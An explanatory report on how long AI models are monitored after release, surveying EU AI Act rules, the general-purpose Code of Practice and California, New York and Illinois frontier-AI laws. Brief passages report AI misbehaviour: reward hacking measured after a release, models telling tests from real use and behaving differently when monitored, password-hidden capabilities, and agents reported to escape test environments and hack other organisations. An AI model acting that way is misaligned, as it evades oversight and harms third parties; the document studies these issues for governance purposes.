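# How long AI models should be monitored after release, and what should happen when monitoring ends

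## What monitoring after release is, and why an AI model's risks may outlast it

Post-deployment monitoring is the collection and review of evidence about an AI model or system after its release. EU law calls this post-market monitoring, and regulators of medicines and medical devices use the term post-market surveillance. According to *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents for high-risk systems. The risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for continuous monitoring and for controlled decommissioning at the end of a system's life.

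Few rules specify how long monitoring must last. Choosing a duration is difficult because a model can keep causing harm after its developer stops offering it, and some harms may take years to appear.

### What monitoring collects, and who collects it

Monitoring draws on usage data, incident reports and repeated tests. Usage data come from logs of what people ask a model to do, what it answers and which accounts break the provider's terms. Incident reports describe cases in which a model caused or contributed to harm. Users, companies and journalists supply them, and public databases such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect them. Developers also repeat tests they ran before release, either on the released model or on a sample of its real traffic.

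In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur. After the release, the team repeated the grading on real GPT-5.4 conversations. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. But "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (behaviour that earns a model credit in training without doing the task as intended), occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The team attributed most of its large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Although the test was far more realistic than most, the team needed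 measurements after release to find this error.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, reports that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Ordinary tests before release can therefore also miss a dangerous capability.

Even a developer that monitors its own model on its own servers sees only part of what happens. The OpenAI team's sample of 1.3 million conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data. It left out ChatGPT's enterprise accounts and all traffic through the API, the interface that other companies use to build products on a model.

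Governments can fill some of the gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that government monitoring in some sectors already yields reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. In US aviation, for instance, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. The report calls for a similar system of adverse event reporting for AI. That system would need an agreed definition of an adverse event, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) documents gaps between the ways existing frameworks define, monitor and report incidents.

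Record retention is a separate duty from monitoring, though the two are easy to confuse because retention rules often set a long, fixed period. A company that must keep its test results for a decade can comply by storing them, without collecting new information or even opening the files.

### Hosted and open-weight models

How much anyone can monitor a model depends first on where it runs. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a partner controls, so that company can log requests, tighten safeguards and end access.

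An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and run. The developer cannot see the requests or the results, and cannot switch off the copies. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, and note that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. A hosted model can end up in the same position if its weights leak. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats a leak like a deliberate release in this respect, because in both cases the developer effectively cannot decommission what others build.

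### What NIST found

Research on monitoring AI after release is still thin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a long catalogue of unsolved questions, leaves out monitoring and review to keep its scope manageable. The fullest survey is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants, and on a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted remarks and excerpts from these sources into six categories of monitoring.

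| Category | Question it answers | A difficulty that practitioners or researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Live use rarely comes with correct answers to check against |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Providers know little about who the users are or what they intend |
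| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when someone is monitoring it |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Many organisations do not check for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

Some complaints applied to all six. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring but could not find them. They said that channels for sharing incidents were weak and that companies had little reason to share, since much of the relevant information is proprietary. Close monitoring also costs money and can intrude on users' privacy. Human factors came up proportionally more in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues saw as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the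 subject.

The survey includes no papers published after June 2025, and its quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. It covers only the AI system and whatever interacts with it directly, not economic trends or the spread of models through society. It discusses open-weight models mainly as an obstacle, and one participant called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

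Rao and colleagues give no figure or rule for how long to monitor. They define the post-deployment period as starting when a system goes into at least partial operation, but give it no end. Their heading "Cadence" covers how often to measure, including participants' questions about whether "continuous" really means continuous. The survey comes closest to addressing length in a passage from L. Berglund's essay *RE-Evaluating AI Models*, which asks "When should we stop re-evaluating models?" Berglund asks whether to stop when the model is withdrawn or when more powerful ones arrive. Under the overheads of monitoring, Rao and colleagues also cite work on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, which suggests that only long-term tracking may reveal "delayed and diffuse impacts".

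### How a risk can change with time

Whether either of Berglund's stopping points makes sense depends on what the risk does as the years pass.

A model's risk per answer may stay constant after release. A hosted chatbot that misstates a drug dose in one answer out of 10,000 will go on doing so at about that rate until someone changes it, though the number of wrong doses will grow with use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a constant rate is the normal assumption because most deployed models do not learn from their users, so an evaluation stays valid until the next update.

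A risk can also fall as defences improve. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in text an AI system reads, succeeded less often over time as developers got better at training models to resist them, although skilled attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. Better training protects only the models that receive it, but other defences also work against older models. Once a vendor repairs a software flaw, for example, a model can no longer exploit it on the repaired systems. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can gain the advantage instead, because they can use the same flaw-finding tools as defenders.

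The case most particular to AI is a risk that rises after release. This can happen because people keep getting better at elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do through better prompts, tools or further training. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested the effect of adding scaffolding (the prompts, rules and software around a model) without changing the model itself. On tests of reasoning about what other people believe, scaffolding raised GPT-5.4-mini's overall score from 0.488 to 0.750. The stronger Gemini-3.5-flash gained less, from 0.761 to 0.871, and did worse on some tasks it had already handled well. These skills are harmless, but the same method could also improve harmful ones. If evaluators cleared a model at release because it could not quite help with a cyberattack, a better scaffold might make it able to help a year later.

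These concerns date back to at least March 2024, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggested adding a safety margin to test results to cover later gains, whether made by the developer or by outsiders who had stolen the weights. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide abilities behind a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Further training worked best. The paper also notes that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models "sometimes long after initial release".

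Does the rise ever stop? Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, offer a short argument that it must, if the weights stay frozen. Suppose the weights set a ceiling B on the quality of the work a system can produce. If the work starts at quality V₀ and each round t of improvement adds η_t, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

and the gains have to shrink towards zero. The inequality gives no date, however, and nobody can read B off a model. Before the ceiling comes into play, the authors suspect, rewriting the scaffold can widen what the system is able to do. That part is a hypothesis about coding agents. The authors, who work at the company OnCorps, designed an experiment to test it and did not run it. They add that current safety frameworks schedule re-assessment around training, so a scaffold that changes between assessments goes unexamined. For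 open-weight models even the ceiling is soft, since anyone with a copy can train it further.

Latent harm appears long after the exposure that caused it. One possible example is the loss of a skill. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the review by Bengio and colleagues, mentions early findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking. If those findings hold up, a pupil who relied on a chatbot at twelve might show the effect at twenty, years after the chatbot was retired. Conversation logs could not settle the question, because they would not show the harm to the person. Casper and colleagues want researchers to study mental-health effects through real-world trials with a gradual release, as in clinical trials.

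Finally, a risk can become irreversible once copies spread. An open-weight image model that someone has altered to produce fake nude pictures of real people will keep working on every computer that holds it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes access through open-weight release as permanent and widely distributed.

A single model can combine several of these patterns. For example, an open-weight model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less dangerous as vendors repair the flaws it can find and more dangerous as users build better tools around it, and no one can recall copies that have been downloaded.

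### Four ways a monitoring duty can end

An end rule is whatever decides when a monitoring duty stops. There are four basic kinds, and lawmakers can combine them.

A fixed end date stops the duty to monitor after a set time, such as five years from release. Companies can budget for it, and regulators can check it without technical judgement. But monitoring then ends regardless of what it has found, and a harm that takes eight years to appear would emerge after a five-year period had ended.

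Under a usage limit, the duty to monitor ends after a set amount of use, such as a hundred million conversations. This suits a constant risk, because rare harms become visible only when enough people have been exposed. Medicines regulators have worked out this relationship in detail. The limit works only if someone can count the use, which a hosting company can do but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot. Also, a hundred million conversations in the first month reveal little about what better ways of drawing out the model's capabilities will make possible in the third year.

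A rule based on a condition ends the duty to monitor once that condition is met, such as a year without a serious incident or a test showing that the model adds nothing to what newer, freely available models can do. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers keep checking after release that indicators of risk stay within set thresholds, and watch for enhancements that change the level of risk. The same thresholds could determine when the checking may stop. Of the four rules, this one follows the risk most closely, but it is also the easiest to manipulate, because a developer that runs its own test has an incentive to pass it.

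Under a withdrawal rule, the duty to monitor ends when the developer stops offering the product. This makes some sense for a hosted model, because new conversations stop and outsiders can no longer elicit further capabilities from it. But latent harms from past conversations remain, and nobody is obliged to look for them. For an open-weight model, taking down the official download page does not stop people from running the copies they already have.

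## The EU AI Act: monitoring until a model is withdrawn

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has two sets of rules on monitoring after release. One covers high-risk AI systems, which are finished products used where mistakes can do serious damage, such as recruitment or border control tools and AI inside medical devices. The other covers general-purpose AI models, which companies build into chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. Both require monitoring by the provider, which is the company or body that puts the system or model on the market under its own name, but neither sets a number of years for it.

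### High-risk systems

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up monitoring that is proportionate to the technology and its risks and based on a written plan. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must collect and analyse data on how its systems perform "throughout their lifetime" to judge whether they still meet the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the systems, or from other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its systems interact with other AI systems.

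The Act does not define "lifetime". Read naturally, the word covers all the years in which people use a system, including any after the provider stops selling it. On this reading, if a provider stops selling a CV-screening tool in 2032 but an employer uses it until 2035, the provider must monitor it until 2035. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to state a system's expected lifetime in the instructions for use. But Article 72 does not refer to that figure, so it is unclear whether the monitoring duty could end when the stated lifetime does.

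Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happen. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In the 2024 text, a provider has at most 15 days to report after learning of an incident, 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is involved. The article sets no end date for this duty. It applies to systems that a provider has placed on the market, so a provider that learns of a death involving a system it has since withdrawn probably still has to report it. This is an inference from the wording, and no court has tested it.

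The Act does specify how long providers must keep records. In the 2024 text, a provider must keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but has to keep the system's logs for only six months unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer. A regulator investigating a slow-moving harm in the fourth year could therefore find that the documentation is complete but the logs have been deleted. Member states must also arrange for the documentation to stay available if a provider goes bankrupt, but Article 72 contains no similar arrangement for monitoring.

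In 2026 the EU loosened the Act's rules on monitoring plans through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The original Article 72 required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to issue a binding template for these plans by 2 February 2026. The Commission then proposed dropping the common template, which it said would give companies more flexibility (proposal as published by the Council of the EU). The version that lawmakers adopted keeps a template but puts it in guidance, due by 2 September 2027. A provider can depart from guidance without automatically breaking the law, so two vendors of similar products could write plans that end monitoring at quite different times.

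The Omnibus also postponed the duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. If the guidance arrives on time, providers will have it three months before the first duties begin. Makers of certain regulated products may include the new monitoring in what they already do under other EU laws, as long as the level of protection is equivalent.

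Some systems may never come under Article 72. According to a European Commission FAQ written before the amendment passed, the Act would apply to high-risk systems already on the market at the start date only if someone significantly modified them, with a separate deadline for systems that public authorities use. If that cut-off has moved with the start date, a private employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it unchanged for ten years without anyone having a duty under the Act to monitor it.

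### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The duties for general-purpose models began earlier, on 2 August 2025. The heaviest apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can designate others. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Providers of smaller models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some paperwork, but the Commission states in its questions and answers on the rules that the licence does not exempt models with systemic risk.

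The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tie these duties to a model's "lifecycle". In the Commission's view, the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main round of training on a large body of data, and covers development, market availability and use. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout. Anything a provider later develops from the same pre-training run counts as the same model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

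A model can leave the systemic-risk class while it is still on sale. When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if new facts have arisen. The Commission expects the standard of "most advanced" to move as capabilities grow, so a model designated in 2026 might no longer meet it by 2028. The duty to monitor such a model would end when it left the class, possibly years before it was retired.

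The Act leaves most of the practical detail to a code of practice prepared by independent experts. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission describes the code as voluntary and explains that providers who sign it can show compliance by following it. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's list does not include Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, all of which have published open-weight models. Companies that have not signed must show compliance in another way, and according to the guidelines they may face more requests for information throughout a model's lifecycle.

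### What signatories must watch

In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues covers monitoring. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to gather information to decide whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable and whether they must update their Model Report. The Model Report explains to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, why the provider considers the model's risks acceptable.

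The measure lists eleven examples of monitoring methods, which signatories must take into account, though they need not adopt all of them. Some, such as analysing the model's inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, work best when the provider hosts the model. Others need no access to users. For example, a provider can search software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people use the model, pay outsiders who find flaws, or support academic studies. A provider that builds the model into its own products must monitor it there too.

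Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) and the version with the fewest safeguards. This last version lets evaluators see what a misuser could do after removing the protections. Signatories may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

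A provider does not have to give this access for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have either passed a full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The newer model must not create a materially different route to harm, score more than negligibly higher on relevant light benchmarks, or have any known feature that would materially raise the risk. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

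Measure 7.6 requires a provider to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. These grounds include new tools or more computing power at run time, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, and better evaluation methods that cast doubt on earlier results. They cover many of the ways risk can rise after release, including the scaffold changes that concern Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, if those changes are material. When the provider itself changes the model, it must finish updating the report before it releases the change.

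Providers must also update the report at least every six months for each of their most capable models on the market. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do) have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk they have identified.

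The exception for unchanged capabilities is hard to apply. For example, it is unclear whether a frozen model's capabilities have changed if outsiders discover a prompting technique that doubles its success at hacking tasks. The Code's glossary describes elicitation as work that enhances a model's capabilities, which suggests that they have, but a provider could reply that the weights are the same. The duty to update the report when new evidence appears would probably cover the discovery anyway, if the provider notices it.

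The six-monthly updates stop once newer models push an older one out of the provider's top group, even if millions of people still use the older model. Berglund lists the arrival of more powerful models as a possible point to stop monitoring, but under the Code it ends only the routine updates, and monitoring continues.

### Reporting incidents and keeping records

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents resemble those of Article 73. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require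 a report. The signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. To find incidents, signatories must look beyond their own systems to police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

Signatories must keep their incident records for at least five years from the date of the record or the incident, whichever is later. They must keep the technical documentation, which covers the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, for at least ten years after release. If a model is withdrawn eight years after release, its technical documentation therefore has to be kept for only two more years.

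### Where each duty ends

The chapter has no single end date, and its duties stop at different events.

| Duty in the Code | What ends it |
|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring (Measure 3.5) | Retirement of the model from the market |
| Six-monthly report updates (Measure 7.6) | Newer models from the same provider overtake it, or it leaves the market |
| Report updates after new evidence (Measure 7.6) | No stated end |
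| Security against theft (Commitment 6) | Publication or secure deletion of the weights |
| Incident reporting (Commitment 9) | The end of the "model lifecycle", which the glossary does not define |

The Code specifies when monitoring ends only in its glossary, which defines post-market monitoring as running from a model's release "until the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". This definition fits poorly with the rest of the framework. Measure 1.2 includes post-market monitoring in the work signatories do continuously along the entire lifecycle, and the Commission's guidelines extend the lifecycle to a model's use. A signatory that stops monitoring on the day of retirement follows the Code's definition, but Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's opening objectives that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

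Security duties can last longer than monitoring, because a thief can steal weights that a company no longer uses. They can also end sooner, since Commitment 6 exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. Given the lag that Casper and colleagues estimate for open-weight models, a hosted model that led the field at release could become exempt within about a year, while it is still on sale and its provider must still monitor it.

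The security exemption does not specify how to compare a model with a downloadable one. A model might be weaker than a downloadable one on general tests but more capable in biology. The rule on similarly safe models is applied to each risk separately, so it would cover that difference, but the exemption refers to capabilities in general. A cautious provider would compare the models in each dangerous field before relaxing its protections, though the wording does not clearly require this.

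### A retired hosted model

A signatory may close a hosted model to all its customers and keep the weights in storage, but companies do not always retire models this completely. A company that removes a model from its chatbot but keeps selling developers access to it is still making it available, so monitoring continues. Monitoring probably also continues if the company retires one version but continues to sell another built on the same pre-training run, since the Commission treats both as one model.

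If the company has withdrawn every version, post-market monitoring and the six-monthly updates end in March under the Code. Outside evaluators lose their right of access, which covers only models on the market. The company must keep protecting the stored weights until it deletes them or a more capable model is available for download. It must still update the Model Report if it learns that the original safety case was wrong, although it no longer has to do the monitoring that would reveal this.

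Whether a company must report an incident discovered after a model is withdrawn depends on how the rules are interpreted. Suppose an inquest in September finds that a conversation with the model in February contributed to a death, and customers lost access in between. The text better supports requiring a report, because the death resulted from use during the lifecycle and Measure 9.3 sets a deadline of ten days from when the company becomes aware, with no limit on the age of the incident. The company could argue that it owes no report because the lifecycle ended when the last customer lost access. That argument would be even weaker if its own staff went on using the model, because the glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory or by others, and the Commission counts use as part of the lifecycle.

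Even under the broader reading, the Code does little about latent harm. A family or a coroner might tell the company about a death, but probably no one would report a gradual loss of skill among former users, which might not qualify as a serious incident anyway.

### An open-weight model taken down but copied

Suppose a signatory publishes a model's weights and thousands of people download them. A year later, the signatory removes the download page because users have found a way to make the model plan cyberattacks. The signatory's duty to protect the weights against theft ended on the day it published them, and removing the page does not restore that duty.

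Whether monitoring ends depends on who has to stop making the model available. If retirement means that the provider stops, the duty ends when the provider takes down its download page. If it means that nobody offers the model on the EU market any longer, the duty continues as long as other websites and hosting companies supply copies, which could be indefinitely. The glossary does not settle which meaning is correct, though its word "retirement" suggests a decision by the provider, and a company would have a strong interest in reading it that way.

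Measure 4.2 lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the steps that a signatory must take, as necessary, when it finds the risks unacceptable. On that reading, a signatory that withdrew an open-weight model for this reason would end its own monitoring duty just when it had concluded that the model was dangerous, while copies kept running. Samwald and colleagues list harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse among the features of a systemic risk, but the definition of monitoring does not account for it. Monitoring could continue after withdrawal, because searching forums, code repositories and malware works as well after a delisting as before, although such searches find only what people leave in public.

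The duty to report incidents is more likely to survive a model's withdrawal. If a model's lifecycle includes its use by other people, then the lifecycle of a copied model continues for as long as anyone runs a copy. The Code is meant to be interpreted in accordance with the AI Office's guidance, which supports this view. The provider would then have to report a serious cyberattack if it learned that one of the copies was involved, even years after it took the model down. A provider could object that this gives it an endless duty over software it cannot see or switch off. But the duty is to report what the provider finds out through reasonable efforts, which is far less demanding than a promise to control every copy.

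According to the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, with duties of their own, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less, so someone who does this would normally fall below the threshold. If the original provider's monitoring duty has also ended, nobody has a duty to monitor the altered version.

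### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has enforced the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, after a first year in which the Commission could not punish breaches. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a hosted model from 2024 that its developer retires early in 2027 may never come under the monitoring rules in practice.

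The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. When evaluating a model, the Commission can demand access to its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. It can also tell the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where confidentiality requires this. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings.

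The same regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it stops. Steps such as a request for information restart the count, normally up to a limit of ten years. So a provider that neglected its monitoring until it retired a model in 2028 could still face a fine in 2033. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly, which lets it act on dangers that emerge late.

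So far the Commission has mostly requested information from companies. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had written to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in December 2026, cites unnamed people as saying that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

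Those incidents happened during testing, so the dispute concerns when a provider's duties begin. Constantin (2026) notes in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, but the Commission considers the lifecycle to begin at the large pre-training run. If the companies challenge a decision before the Court of Justice, the judges may have to define "lifecycle", and their ruling could also affect how long a provider must report incidents involving a retired model.

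## US state laws and developers' own safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois regulate the company that trains a model, whereas the EU's rules apply to the model for as long as it is on the market. None of the three states' laws on the most powerful AI models requires a developer to monitor a released model for a set period. Instead, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and reduce the most serious risks. How closely a company monitors a model after release therefore depends mostly on what it has promised.

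### Who the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first and has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, but its rules on frameworks and audits start a year later.

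The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three laws as sharing one template. Their definitions are nearly identical. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations can be subject to the EU's strictest requirements but to none in these states. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

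The laws cover catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. Slow, scattered harms, such as a gradual loss of skill among pupils, do not fit this definition however many people they affect.

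### What developers must publish and report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must review its framework at least once a year and publish the new text of any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

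Large developers also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They do so every three months by default, though a company can propose a different interval. No similar schedule exists for models that the public uses.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
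| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Record retention | Five years for material the developer redacts from published documents | Same as California | Same as California, plus the audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and five more years |
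| Company disclosure statement | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

A critical safety incident can take four forms. Three involve actual harm: a catastrophic risk that materialises, tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and a loss of control that leads to death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU Code of Practice has a much broader list, which includes single deaths and thefts of weights that hurt nobody. A chatbot conversation that contributed to one user's suicide would probably not count as a critical safety incident in any of the three states.

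Only Illinois requires an independent audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to test its compliance with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

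An audit could make a company's promise to monitor old models more credible. If its framework commits it to retesting each released model every six months, the auditor would have to report whether it did so. But periodic reassessment of released models is not among the ten topics that the statutes require a framework to cover. The closest topics are reviewing risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model and identifying critical safety incidents. A framework can therefore meet the legal requirements without a retesting schedule, in which case the auditor would have no schedule to check.

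### Duties that follow a particular model

The developer writes a transparency report for a particular model only once and never has to update it if the model stays the same. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Better scaffolding built by outsiders would almost certainly not count as such a modification, because the developer has not released a new version.

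The duty to report incidents lasts longer. It covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", regardless of the model's age. The definition of catastrophic risk includes storing a model as well as using it, so a retired model on the company's servers can still lead to a reportable incident. An open-weight model probably remains covered, since deployment includes making a model available for others to copy and modify.

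However, the duty to report begins only when the developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe that one happened. None of the statutes specifies how hard a developer must look for incidents. A company that stopped searching for misuse of an old model would have less to report, and would break the law only if it had promised in its framework to keep searching.

New York's law is also limited to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A hosted model that its developer has retired and stored in another state might therefore fall outside it, while an open-weight model would remain covered as long as someone in New York ran a copy. The office within New York's Department of Financial Services that will administer the act may consider additional reporting requirements, and could perhaps use that power to require periodic updates on released models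 without a new statute.

Illinois's rule on audit reports is the only one in the three laws that measures a period from the end of a model's deployment. A developer must keep the full report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, this refers to "the model". On that reading, a company that withdrew a model in June 2030 would keep the related audit reports until June 2035. But each audit covers the company's compliance as a whole, which may involve several models. If "a frontier model" means any frontier model, the five years would not begin until the company had stopped deploying all of them. Either way, the company must keep a report about its procedures but has no duty to collect new evidence about the model.

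### Falling below the thresholds

A company can lose its status as a large developer while people are still using its models, because the revenue test is based on the previous calendar year. Suppose a company earns $600 million in 2028 and $450 million in 2029. From January 2030 it would no longer need a framework, an annual audit in Illinois or a disclosure statement in New York or Illinois. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a small subsidiary of a rich group would still be a large developer.

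A company that stopped counting as large would still have to report incidents and publish transparency reports, because those duties apply to all frontier developers. But the main penalties in all three laws, including those for failing to report an incident, apply only to large developers, so the company would face no fine under these laws if it didn't report a catastrophe involving its old model. Companies are also most likely to cut safety staff when they are in financial trouble.

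The computing threshold works differently, because the amount of computing that went into a model cannot fall. A model above 10²⁶ operations stays above the threshold unless lawmakers raise it. By January 2027, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models at the frontier. If the legislature raised the threshold to 10²⁷, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations would stop being a frontier model, even if millions of people still used it. Its developer would no longer have to report critical safety incidents involving it, though the law would encourage it to.

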